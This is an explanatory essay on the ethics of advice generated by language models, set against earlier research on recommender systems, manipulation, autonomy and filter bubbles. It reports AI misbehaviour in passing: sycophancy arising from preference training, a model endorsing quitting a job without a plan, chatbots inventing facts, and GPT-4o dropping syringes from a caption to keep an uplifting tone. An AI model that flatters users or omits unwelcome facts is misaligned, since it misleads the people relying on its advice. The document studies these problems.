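# The ethics of advice and recommendations generated by language models

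## How recommender systems and chatbots come to recommend something

Generated advice is text in which a language model answers a user by telling them what to think, choose, say or do. People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy, whether to leave a job and who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and they get an answer about their own case. The ethics of generated advice concerns what providers (the companies that run these systems) owe their users, what harm the advice may do, and who should be held responsible for it.

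Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from work on recommender systems, an older kind of software that scores existing items (films, news stories, job advertisements) for a particular user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Philosophers and computer scientists spent years studying the problems these systems can cause. These include filter bubbles (a narrowed range of information that results from personalised selection), manipulation, and the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity and opportunity to decide by their own reasons and values. Writers disagree about how much of this applies to chatbots. Some expect the same harms in a stronger form, some think language models could repair the faults of the older systems, and others would start from the ethics of human advisers, such as doctors and lawyers. The dispute depends a good deal on how each technology arrives at what it shows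 a person.

### Ranking items from a catalogue

A recommender system starts from a catalogue. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting as a website that suggests to each visitor a small personalised selection from a large collection. A video platform may hold many millions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens the app, so large systems generally work in stages. A fast, crude step gathers perhaps a thousand candidates, such as videos from accounts the user follows, videos that similar users watched and videos that match a recent search. A slower, more accurate model then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, watch it to the end, save it or hide it.

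Recommender systems base their predictions on records of past behaviour. Deldjoo and colleagues divide these into explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as views and clicks. Esade's *The battle for our attention and the risk of the 'filter bubble'* describes how the methods have changed. Early systems used collaborative filtering, which compares users with similar profiles. Matrix factorisation, which came next, represents every user and every item as a list of numbers, and a good match between two lists indicates that the user will probably like the item. Deep learning later let engineers use more complicated signals.

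The last step turns the predictions into a single number for each item:

score(user, item) = Σₖ wₖ × P(action k | user, item)

P is the predicted probability that the user will take action k, and wₖ is the weight that the provider attaches to that action. A weight can be negative, for instance when the action is hiding the item. The software sorts the candidates by score and shows the top few.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a user has been searching for videos about leaving a job, and two candidate videos remain. The provider gives a click a weight of 1 and watching to the end a weight of 2.

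| Video | P(click) | P(watch to end) | P(save) | Score if a save counts 5 | Score if a save counts 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I quit with no plan" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| "Seven questions before you resign" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

If a save is worth 5, the first video scores 1 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.55 and ranks first. Raising that weight to 10 puts the second video well ahead, and the two tie at 5.5. The user, the videos and the predictions are the same in both cases. The ranking changed because someone at the provider thought that saving a video was a better sign of lasting value than clicking on it, and raised the weight of a save.

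### Writing an answer token by token

A language model has no catalogue of answers. Its basic operation is to take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After the question "Should I quit my job?" and the opening "It depends on", the model might assign 0.3 to "what", 0.25 to "your", 0.2 to "how" and very little to each of tens of thousands of others. The software draws one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of three paragraphs takes several hundred rounds of this. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the steps:

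P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on a second try. Early words also constrain later ones, so a reply that opens with "Yes" will mostly go on to justify that answer, unless the model has first written out some reasoning, as many current models do.

The probabilities come from training. Engineers first adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, which includes advice columns, guides to employment law and a great many forum threads about bad managers. A model fresh from this stage continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Preference training does most of the rest: it trains the model to produce the answers that people rate or choose more highly. In the classic version, people compare two answers to the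 same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these choices to fit a reward model, r(x, y), which gives higher numbers to the kinds of answer people picked. They then adjust the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this training began. The first term is the average reward of the answers π generates. The second term penalizes drift from π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgement, training without the penalty tends to produce odd text that scores highly but reads badly.

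In the optimal solution to this problem, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the job question has only two possible answers. The starting model warmly endorses quitting 20% of the time and asks about savings and other offers the other 80%. If raters slightly prefer the endorsement, so that its reward is 2 against 1, its share rises to about 40% with β = 1 and about 65% with β = 0.5. The shift comes from the raters' taste and the provider's setting of β, even though nobody instructed the model to favour quitting. In the same way, preference training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the case warrants.

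The grader can also be a machine. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes training the model on invented relationship problems. Claude writes two responses to each problem, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against the company's "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. This replaces the raters' taste with a written standard, but someone still has to write that standard. Anthropic considers it an open question what good guidance from AI would be.

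### What goes into the prompt

Training produces one model for everybody. Personalisation, which means adapting the output to what the system holds or infers about the user, happens mostly in the prompt. The prompt is the full text that the model receives before it begins a reply. The user types only part of it, and the provider's software puts other material ahead of the user's text, beginning with standing instructions called the system prompt.

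*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The researchers personalised the chatbot in two ways. For one group, software updated a running summary after each day's conversation and added it to the next day's system prompt. This is a simple version of memory, a record of a user's earlier conversations that a chatbot is given when it answers. For another group, a language model turned answers to an intake questionnaire into a short profile in ordinary words. For example, a score of 4 out of 5 on one scale became "often stays on task". Commercial chatbots similarly get information about users from pages where users describe themselves, such as ChatGPT's "custom instructions", and from connections to other apps.

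A recommender system typically represents a user as a list of numbers that it estimates from behaviour. A chatbot's profile of a user can be a paragraph of text, and much of it may come from what the user volunteered. The user could read and correct it if the provider shows it. The profile can still mislead, because a summary that records "unhappy at work" after one bad week may stay in the prompt for months.

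Web search results also reach the model through the prompt. The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software pastes passages from them into the prompt before the model continues. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The passages change the probabilities of what the model writes next, usually making the answer more factually accurate, but the model can still misreport them.

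### One question through both systems

Suppose an accounts clerk types "should I quit my job?" into the search box of a video platform. The system treats the words as a query and gathers matching videos. It adds others based on her viewing history (she watched two videos about burnout last week), predicts how she will react to each one, and ranks them. She gets a page of thumbnails with a stranger's resignation story at the top and a checklist underneath. A job site would show her vacancies. Neither site answers her question, and she still has to decide what to open and what to make of it.

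She then puts the same words to a chatbot. The prompt contains the provider's instructions, a memory that she has a mortgage and complained about her manager in March, perhaps a passage about notice periods from the web, and her question. The chatbot replies in continuous prose that mentions the mortgage, takes a view or proposes some steps, and explains why. A friend would probably have asked what had happened first. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier research that language models rarely ask clarifying questions where a person would. They tend to fill in whatever the user left out and commit to an answer. Anthropic gives a cautionary example of a model telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

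The video platform could only show the clerk videos that already existed, whereas the chatbot generated its answer when she asked. No researcher or regulator could have reviewed that answer beforehand, and perhaps nobody but her will ever read it. Generating text also allows a chatbot to make things up. A recommended video may be full of nonsense, but it is a real video that somebody made. A chatbot can state a notice period that appears in no contract or statute, in the same even tone as the true sentences around it.

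The results page also showed her what ranked second and third. A chatbot may mention several options in its reply, but she cannot see the other replies it might have written, including the one that asks about her savings.

A chatbot gives the clerk reasons and the chance to argue with them. Deldjoo and colleagues observe that traditional recommenders prioritize accurate prediction over transparency, whereas generative models can explain a recommendation and revise it immediately in response to the user's criticism. If the clerk writes back that her manager is leaving in June, she gets a revised answer. This is an advantage over a thumbnail, but the reasons are also generated text and may not describe the computation that produced the advice. When an answer changes under questioning, it is also hard to tell from the outside whether the model has used new information or just gone along with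 the user.

### Mixed systems and kinds of recommendation

Recommender systems and chatbots are merging in current products. A chatbot that gets a question about laptops may call a search engine or a shopping ranker and then describe the top results in prose. Marc Torrens, who teaches at the Spanish business school Esade, thinks one of the likelier futures is a language model used as a conversational layer over existing recommenders, because a language model on its own is not designed to rank a large catalogue.

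Recommender systems also use language models. Deldjoo and colleagues survey systems that use them to interpret a description of someone's taste, to handle new items that hardly anyone has clicked on yet, and to write explanations. In a technique called generative retrieval, the model writes out the identifier of the recommended item token by token, so choosing from the catalogue becomes a form of text generation. Some systems can also generate the item itself, such as a short personalised video. The clerk's question about her job may pass through a ranker even though she sees only prose, because the order of the search results affects which page on notice periods goes into the prompt.

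For ethical purposes, it helps to look at what the person receives, whichever kind of system produced it. A ranked item is an existing thing with a place in an order, like the resignation video. A product suggestion is prose that recommends an existing thing, as when a chatbot picks a laptop to fit a budget. The user can look up the laptop's price and test results, and a seller stands to gain from the suggestion. This use is already common. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found that 51% of UK adults use AI search tools in their personal lives to look for products, services and advice.

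Advice on how to act, such as "Wait until the bonus comes through, then give notice", has no manufacturer and no reviews. Whether it was good advice depends on what the clerk cares about, and partly on how things would have gone if she had stayed, which nobody will find out. The commercial interest is less visible but still present, since the growth of personal conversation could help OpenAI's advertising business, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

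### How many people ask, and about what

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT and that practical guidance is among its main uses, along with writing and looking for information. Practical guidance is a much wider category than personal advice, since it includes tutoring and how-to instructions. "Asking", the largest category outside work, is also much wider, since it covers any request for information or clarification. About half of all messages in OpenAI's 2025 study counted as asking, but only 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection, as ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* pointed out.

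Anthropic researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and looked for those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their own lives. Roughly 6% qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Career questions like the clerk's therefore made up about one in 65 of the filtered conversations. Claude's users are not typical of the public, and an automated classifier sorted the conversations.

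Asking chatbots for personal advice looks rarer when researchers count messages or conversations than when they count people. If someone sends ninety-nine messages about spreadsheets and one about her marriage, only 1% of her messages are personal, but in a survey she counts fully as someone who seeks such advice. The most recent British figure comes from a poll of 2,000 adults by the research firm Opinium, which the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released on 22 October 2026. In the poll, 21% of all adults and 42% of Generation Z adults said they use chatbots for personal guidance. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reported that, of those who use AI for personal advice, 54% found it more helpful than family and friends and another 30% found the two equally helpful.

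Other surveys give different numbers, largely, it seems, because their questions differ. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a July poll of 2,000 UK adults, conducted by Opinium for the price-comparison service Uswitch, in which 43% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice on something personal, most often health, money or career. More people will have asked about their money at least once than use a chatbot for personal guidance. Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults, in which 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly turned to them for personal and emotional support, a category that included help with important decisions. In the United States, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, 20% used chatbots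 for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Both percentages are of all adults, about half of whom do not use chatbots at all.

How people phrase the request also matters. The clerk could ask "should I quit?" or ask what to consider before quitting. Cheng and colleagues use the term "oracle use" for asking a chatbot to make a judgement or decision on a subjective personal question rather than help the person reach one. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, about 45% of requests about choosing an action asked for a decision, and the rest asked for options or approaches. Of the requests about interpreting a situation or judging someone's conduct, more than 90% asked for a verdict.

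To follow the trend, the same researchers persuaded 52 American users to run their chat histories, 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, through a tool that labelled each request. Among personal questions, the odds that a given person's request took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests stayed roughly flat as a share of all messages, but their number more than doubled each year because people were using chatbots more for everything. The researchers had recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters, so the figures show how such users change but not how common they are.

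It is harder to establish whether people follow a chatbot's advice, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a transcript does not record what the user did afterwards. In the Uswitch poll, 18% of UK adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026) reports that, of the 837 respondents who had turned to AI for advice, 23% said wrong advice had caused them a real problem. The most common problem was embarrassment or upset, followed by financial loss and health scares. These are people's own accounts, from a poll that a company commissioned for publicity, and they leave out anyone who took bad advice and never noticed.

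## What the ethics of recommender systems found

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists had been arguing about recommender systems for over a decade before people began asking chatbots for personal advice. In *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (2020), Milano, Taddeo and Floridi searched five databases for this work and found only 37 relevant publications. They sorted the concerns these raised into six overlapping areas: inappropriate content, privacy, autonomy and personal identity, opacity, fairness, and effects on society.

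### Six concerns and two distinctions

A recommender system may show people things that they, or their society, consider wrong or harmful. Early proposals put a filter in front of the ranking. One based the filter on a region's accepted norms, and another let each user adjust it. Milano and colleagues point out that a government that controlled such a filter could use it to keep politically sensitive material from its citizens.

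Privacy problems can arise when a company collects data without consent, when the data leak, or when the software infers things about users. With collaborative filtering, a system that has plenty of data about other people can build a fairly accurate profile of someone who has shared very little, so withholding data only partly protects a person's privacy.

The same profiles raise a less familiar worry about identity. People usually understand themselves through social categories such as their job, age or religion. A recommender system may instead group the accounts clerk with users who watch videos about burnout, buy running shoes and log in after midnight. The group has no name, so she could hardly recognise herself in it or object to it, and its boundaries shift as other users change their behaviour. The system's opacity makes this worse, because she cannot see why it recommended an item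 or judge whether the reason is good.

Unfairness often comes from the data. If a job site has shown women few engineering vacancies, it has few records of women responding to them, so it may keep showing women few such vacancies. For society as a whole, the main fears are that personalised news isolates people from other viewpoints and that small, very active groups can exploit the software's feedback to push their material up the ranking.

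Milano and colleagues classify these problems by whether they reduce utility (leave someone worse off) or violate a right, and by whether they cause immediate harm or expose someone to a risk of harm.

| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lost utility | An inaccurate recommendation | Trying out a new version of the ranking on some users |
| Violated right | Unfair treatment | Weak security that could leak sensitive information |

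A job site that wastes a minute of the clerk's time with a dull vacancy can make up for it with a better one tomorrow, but good recommendations tomorrow do not make up for hiding well-paid vacancies from her because she is a woman. Milano and colleagues class unfairness and encroachment on autonomy as immediate violations of rights, and privacy problems and polarisation as exposure to the risk of such violations. Exposing someone to a risk can itself be wrong. A doctor who treats a patient negligently wrongs him even if he recovers. By the same reasoning, a company that stores its users' medical searches carelessly wrongs them even if nobody steals the data.

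Most of the publications looked at recommendations only from the user's side. In their follow-up paper, *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, Milano, Taddeo and Floridi count four groups with interests at stake: the users, the suppliers of the items, the company that runs the system, and society. A hotel may lose bookings if it drops down the list. The company's interests can conflict with the user's, as when a dating service loses a subscriber by finding her the perfect partner. A wildlife reserve may suffer if a route through it becomes a popular recommendation. Sometimes a recommendation also concerns a particular outsider, such as the friend for whom someone is buying a birthday present.

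These interests are not always suspect. Online shops often boost unpopular products so that less of the catalogue goes unsold. Milano and colleagues think this may be a legitimate aim, though engineers tend to describe it as a bias added to an otherwise accurate system. Milano and colleagues would rather include the aim openly in the system's objective, so that someone has to decide how to weigh it against the customer's interest in a better match.

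### Autonomy and manipulation

Autonomy is the hardest of these ideas to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) follows a common philosophical division between competency and authenticity. An autonomous person is competent to think a choice through and act on the result, and her motives are authentic in that she would endorse them as her own on reflection. She doesn't have to reflect on every action, as long as she could.

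Philosophers disagree about what makes a decision someone's own. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, contrast internalist and externalist accounts. Internalists hold that the decision must express the person's own desires, judgements or plans. Externalists hold that it must also respond to reasons that others could recognise as good ones. Suppose the clerk resigns in a fury, fully endorses her anger, and ignores that she cannot pay her mortgage. An internalist could well count her decision as autonomous, but an externalist might not. A third group looks at the person's circumstances, because a capacity to choose is of limited use to someone with no real alternatives.

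Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish autonomy as a capacity from the right to have others respect it. A company that designs its website to mislead visitors disregards that right even if experienced visitors see through the trick and decide as well as before. An experiment can therefore show that people's decisions got worse, but not whether a company treated them with respect.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, often without their noticing. Some philosophers define it as influence that goes around rational deliberation, as a subliminal message would. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as trickery of the kind Iago uses on Othello. Susser and colleagues' account is closest to the trickery view. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting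 a vulnerability. In their example, a psychiatrist's online advertisement simply informs people when it appears on a health website where they are looking for a doctor. The same advertisement is manipulative if an advertiser shows it only to people it suspects are depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

Suppose a job site wants the clerk to buy its £80 CV-writing service. It could use rational persuasion by telling her, truthfully, that the service includes two rewrites and costs less than its rivals, which gives her a reason that she can check and reject. It could nudge her by putting the offer at the top of the page, which makes her more likely to buy without removing any option or significantly changing what the options cost. It could manipulate her by working out from her late-night searches when she is most anxious and holding the offer back until then. Or it could openly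 coerce her by refusing to show her any vacancies until she paid.

Some nudges are also manipulative. Susser and colleagues say this depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or helps to correct one. They do not object to a nutrition label, which encourages people to stop and think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is more doubtful, because the arrangement works best on people who do not think about it. They accept that the benefit may justify it, but hold that manipulation always carries some harm, even when people end up healthier, because the harm lies in how the decision came about.

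One difficulty with this account is that a sign above the salad explaining the arrangement would seem to end the manipulation, even if most customers read it and still took whatever was in front of them. A philosopher who defines manipulation as non-rational influence could say that the sign had changed nothing important. Susser and colleagues would answer that customers who know about an influence can allow for it.

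### Software that adjusts its influence

The cafeteria arranges its food the same way for everyone. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, is more worried about nudges that adapt. She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump slows an ambulance and a speeding teenager alike. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores it, calculates a new one from the car's position and live traffic data. Google also collects the driver's data and can adjust the guidance to trends among all its users. Yeung calls this continuously updated, personalised influence a hypernudge.

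Yeung thinks adaptive influence gives companies a power that builders of speed humps never had, because one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once. In an experiment that became public in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to see whether emotions spread from person to person. Still, power and adaptation do not make an influence wrong by themselves. A driver who has asked for the quickest way home has little reason to object when the route keeps updating. Yeung's criticism is stronger when the company's aim differs from the user's, for instance when a search engine arranges its results partly to increase the value of its advertising space.

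Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, put this conflict of aims into a simple model. They treat a recommender system as a program that gets a reward when the user does something, such as click. For each action a that it could take, such as showing a particular headline, it estimates

expected reward(a) = Σⱼ P(sⱼ | a, sᵢ) × U(a, sⱼ)

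Here sᵢ is the present situation, sⱼ is a possible outcome, P is the probability of that outcome if the program takes action a, and U is the reward for that outcome. The program takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a click is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. An honest headline that 10% of users would click scores 0.10, and a misleading one that 25% would click scores 0.25. The program shows the misleading headline, even if nearly everyone who clicks is disappointed, because disappointment is worth 0.

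Burr and colleagues distinguish four ways a recommender system can get a user to click. A promotional video that the user cannot skip is mild coercion, and clickbait is deception. What they call trading benefits both sides, as when a shop recommends something the customer is glad to find. Nudging works on the user's biases and may help or harm the user. A system that learns from clicks alone cannot distinguish a good trade from an exploited weakness, since both count as success. Over longer periods, they add, such a system may also change what its users believe and want.

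Software can learn by trial and error to exploit anxious people, even if no engineer planned it. This is a problem for a definition of manipulation that requires intention. Perhaps the company intends the manipulation if it sees the pattern in its data and leaves the system running, but that would not cover a company that never checked.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, replied to Susser and colleagues that definitions alone cannot establish that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous, and that the claim has to be tested.

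### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Researchers have done far more testing on another of the six concerns, the effect on society. Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) popularized the fear that recommender systems narrow what each user sees. This narrowing, which he called a filter bubble, supposedly comes from a loop in which a user clicks on political posts she agrees with, the software treats the clicks as a success, and it shows her more of the same.

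Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), argues that this idea had become mixed up with a different one. He uses "epistemic bubble" for any social network or set of sources that leaves out relevant voices, whether or not software is responsible. Someone who gets all his news from friends who teach aesthetics may hear about every new opera but miss that his country is sliding into fascism. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble created by technology. Either kind can make people overconfident as well as ignorant, because they keep hearing agreement and mistake it for independent confirmation. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to a man who reads several copies of the same newspaper and believes the headline a little more each time.

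In an echo chamber, people hear from outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen draws on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who constantly attacked the mainstream media and gave his listeners reasons to dismiss whatever it reported. Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Providing missing information can burst a bubble, because its members have no particular reason to reject it, but may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect hostile outsiders to say such things.

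### Experiments on social media feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested whether filter bubbles drive political division by replacing some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. They published their results in 2023. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change, according to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) summarises a similar finding, that exposure to sources on the user's own side made no detectable difference.

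Research on video had similar results. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments in which they made the recommendations on a site built to resemble YouTube more slanted or more balanced. Over the short period they studied, this had little effect on viewers' opinions about policy.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning an algorithm off was the wrong way to test its effects. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned American users of the platform to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could also measure the effect of turning the algorithm on.

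Switching it on made an overall index of opinions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. This shift is small enough that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had switched would have the more conservative score roughly 53 times in 100. Some individual answers moved noticeably, though. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from about 20% to 25%, and people who had switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party stayed the same.

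Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, probably because people who got the algorithmic feed had started to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts a person follows. This could also explain why the Meta trial found no effect on opinions, since it removed the algorithm from people who had already been using it. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

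The trial gives Pariser limited support. A filter bubble should have shown Democrats fewer conservative posts, but conservative material made up 9.3% of the political content in their algorithmic feeds, against 5.4% in their chronological ones. The algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side. On average, it made conservative posts 20% more likely to appear and liberal posts 3% more likely, and it cut posts from news organisations by 58%. Users' opinions seem to have moved because of what this one company's algorithm was promoting at the time.

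Piccardi and colleagues left X's algorithm running and changed the order of the posts it delivered. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users to install a browser extension that passed their feed to a language model. The model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four features counted as harmful. After three days of ordinary use, the extension moved these posts down the feed for a week in one experiment and inserted more of them for a week in another. Each experiment had a control group whose feed stayed as it was.

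Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change, which took a week, to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees), and the final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded later. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

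Unlike the Meta trial and Gauthier and colleagues, this trial found an effect on hostility between parties. It also targeted hostile posts directly. Earlier attempts to reduce polarisation by showing people more content from the other side had mixed results, and at least one made it worse. That fits Nguyen's warning about exposure, although those studies would have had to measure trust to confirm it. The evidence that hostile content divides people is currently stronger than the evidence that agreeable content does.

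### Harms that are harder to establish

There is good evidence that companies can infer private information that users never disclosed. Burr and colleagues cite research in which people's "likes" correlated strongly with their sexual orientation, ethnicity and political views. It is less clear how often companies use such inferences against people. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements but, as Susser and colleagues note, it did not deny that it could.

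Harm to mental health is a more serious charge. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) collects much of the case for it. Amnesty International found in 2023 that TikTok showed a disproportionate amount of distressing material to users who had expressed an interest in mental health. Internal TikTok documents that emerged through litigation also link compulsive use to anxiety and poor memory. Amnesty's finding is about what users were shown, though, and the link in the documents is a correlation. Anxious teenagers may use TikTok more, TikTok may make teenagers anxious, or both. This evidence cannot separate these possibilities. A randomised trial could, but it would be hard to justify showing distressing videos to vulnerable children.

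On autonomy, Klenk and Hancock's objection has only a partial answer. In the reranking trial on X, about 74% of participants, including the control groups, noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes that had not been made. So a new order of posts can alter people's feelings without their realising it, which is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would disown those feelings if they knew the cause. The claim that profiling disturbs people's sense of who they are rests almost entirely on philosophical argument.

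### The principles that emerged

Writers on recommender systems nevertheless made similar recommendations, most often for transparency. A system can explain why an item appeared, or tell the user what would have had to be different for it not to appear. A shopper might learn, for example, that she would not have seen an advertisement for dog food if she had not been looking at dog collars. This is useful, but it doesn't explain why she saw that particular brand. Explanations can also have side effects. If a site tells people that it recommends a product because it is popular, more of them may buy it, which makes it more popular. Susser and colleagues add that a notice is not enough to protect people from manipulation, because they would need to know who is trying to influence them, by what method and for what purpose.

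User control would go further by letting people adjust their own filters, decide who gets their data and opt out of experiments. Milano and colleagues support the aim but think it easily becomes a way to pass responsibility to the user. People with the time and skill to manage the settings get better protection than people without. The settings can also reveal information, because a person who blocks a subject discloses that it bothers her. And since collaborative filtering learns about each user from all the others, no individual can switch it off completely.

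A system can recommend a wider range of items by accepting some loss of relevance. One proposal is to let users choose among ready-made "personae" for the algorithm, which differ in how much novelty and variety they provide. Users may choose a narrow selection, however, and other writers would put society's interest in a balanced public debate first. The experiments complicate both approaches, because a wider mix of political views has not reliably reduced hostility, and the intervention that did reduce it worked by ranking hostile posts lower.

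Fairness applies to suppliers as well as users. A new musician on a streaming service struggles if the system keeps recommending artists whom listeners already know, even if every listener is happy with the result. A system can treat its users fairly and its suppliers unfairly, or the reverse. Fairness to users alone has several definitions, and some of them conflict. Engineers cannot satisfy them all by improving the software, so someone has to choose among them.

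Accountability concerns who is responsible for a system and to whom they answer. Yeung doubts that consent can make a system legitimate when users have little idea what they are agreeing to. Milano and colleagues likewise want the burden to stay with the system's designers and operators, who set its objective and can see how it balances different groups' interests. Since companies guard the details as trade secrets, Machidon argues for outside oversight and legal liability in addition to ethical design. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires independent audits of the largest platforms.

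## The case that the same harms carry over and grow

Some researchers expect generated advice to repeat the harms of recommender systems and to make several of them worse. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. A recommender system adapts to each user, learns from signs of approval, holds intimate data and serves a provider with interests of its own.
2. These four features cause filter bubbles, manipulation, loss of privacy and the other familiar harms.
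3. Chatbots that give advice have the same four features.
4. Chatbots will therefore tend to cause the same harms.
5. A chatbot also interprets the user's situation, judges it and gives reasons, in a voice that people trust.
6. Advice of that kind influences people more than a list of items does.
7. The harms from chatbots will therefore tend to be worse.

This is an argument from analogy, so it works only if the two technologies cause harm in the same way. Calling both a video feed and a chatbot's reply "personalised" doesn't show that the chatbot will radicalise its users, even if the feed does, because other personalised products, such as tailored clothes, carry no such risk.

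### Where the predictions come from

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made many of the predictions before any widely used chatbot adapted to individual users. They combined existing lists of AI risks with research on recommender systems, social media and other internet technologies.

| | Benefits of personalised models | Risks of personalised models |
|---|---|---|
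| For individuals | Efficiency; usefulness; autonomy; empathy and companionship | Effort of giving feedback; addiction and overreliance; homogenisation and reinforced bias; profiling; treating the model as human; loss of privacy |
| For society | Inclusion and accessibility; representation of diverse values; wider participation in shaping models; productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; job losses; environmental harm |

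Several risks come from the same process as a benefit. A model that suits its user better is easier to depend on, and one that seems to understand her is easier to confide in. Kirk and colleagues list autonomy as a benefit because users would gain some control over the model's behaviour, which companies and their raters otherwise decide. They called their taxonomy a first version and expected to revise it.

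*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report written mostly by Google researchers, draws more specific lessons from recommender systems, including one about timing. Recommender systems tend to optimize for clicks because a click comes at once, while a benefit to someone's life may take years. An assistant that learns only from what users choose could make the same mistake, especially if its maker earns more from a product people enjoy than from one that does them good.

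Users also adapt to the system. If a user becomes happier with its suggestions over time, the system may have learned her tastes or changed them. Her satisfaction scores would rise in both cases, so the company could mistake manipulation for good service.

Gabriel and colleagues argue that chatbots will be worse mainly because of the effects of conversation. People more readily believe a speaker who seems trustworthy and expert, and a chatbot can sound expert on almost anything. It may also seem familiar if it remembers personal details. A chatbot can flatter people or play on their fears, which a row of thumbnails can do only crudely.

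### Content, opacity and fairness

These predictions can be checked against the six areas of concern that Milano and colleagues identified in recommender systems. Inappropriate content is the simplest. A video platform may recommend a video that encourages self-harm, and a chatbot may write something similar. The chatbot's version could be worse because it can address the user's own circumstances and because no moderator could have removed it beforehand.

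Attempts to make a system safer can create a further problem, according to *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who work at Pinterest, looked at recommender systems that use generative models behind the scenes, for instance to caption images. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and told it to use a positive, uplifting tone where possible. It wrote a cheerful caption about joining a movement for a cleaner planet and left out the syringes. Without the instruction, it described them accurately.

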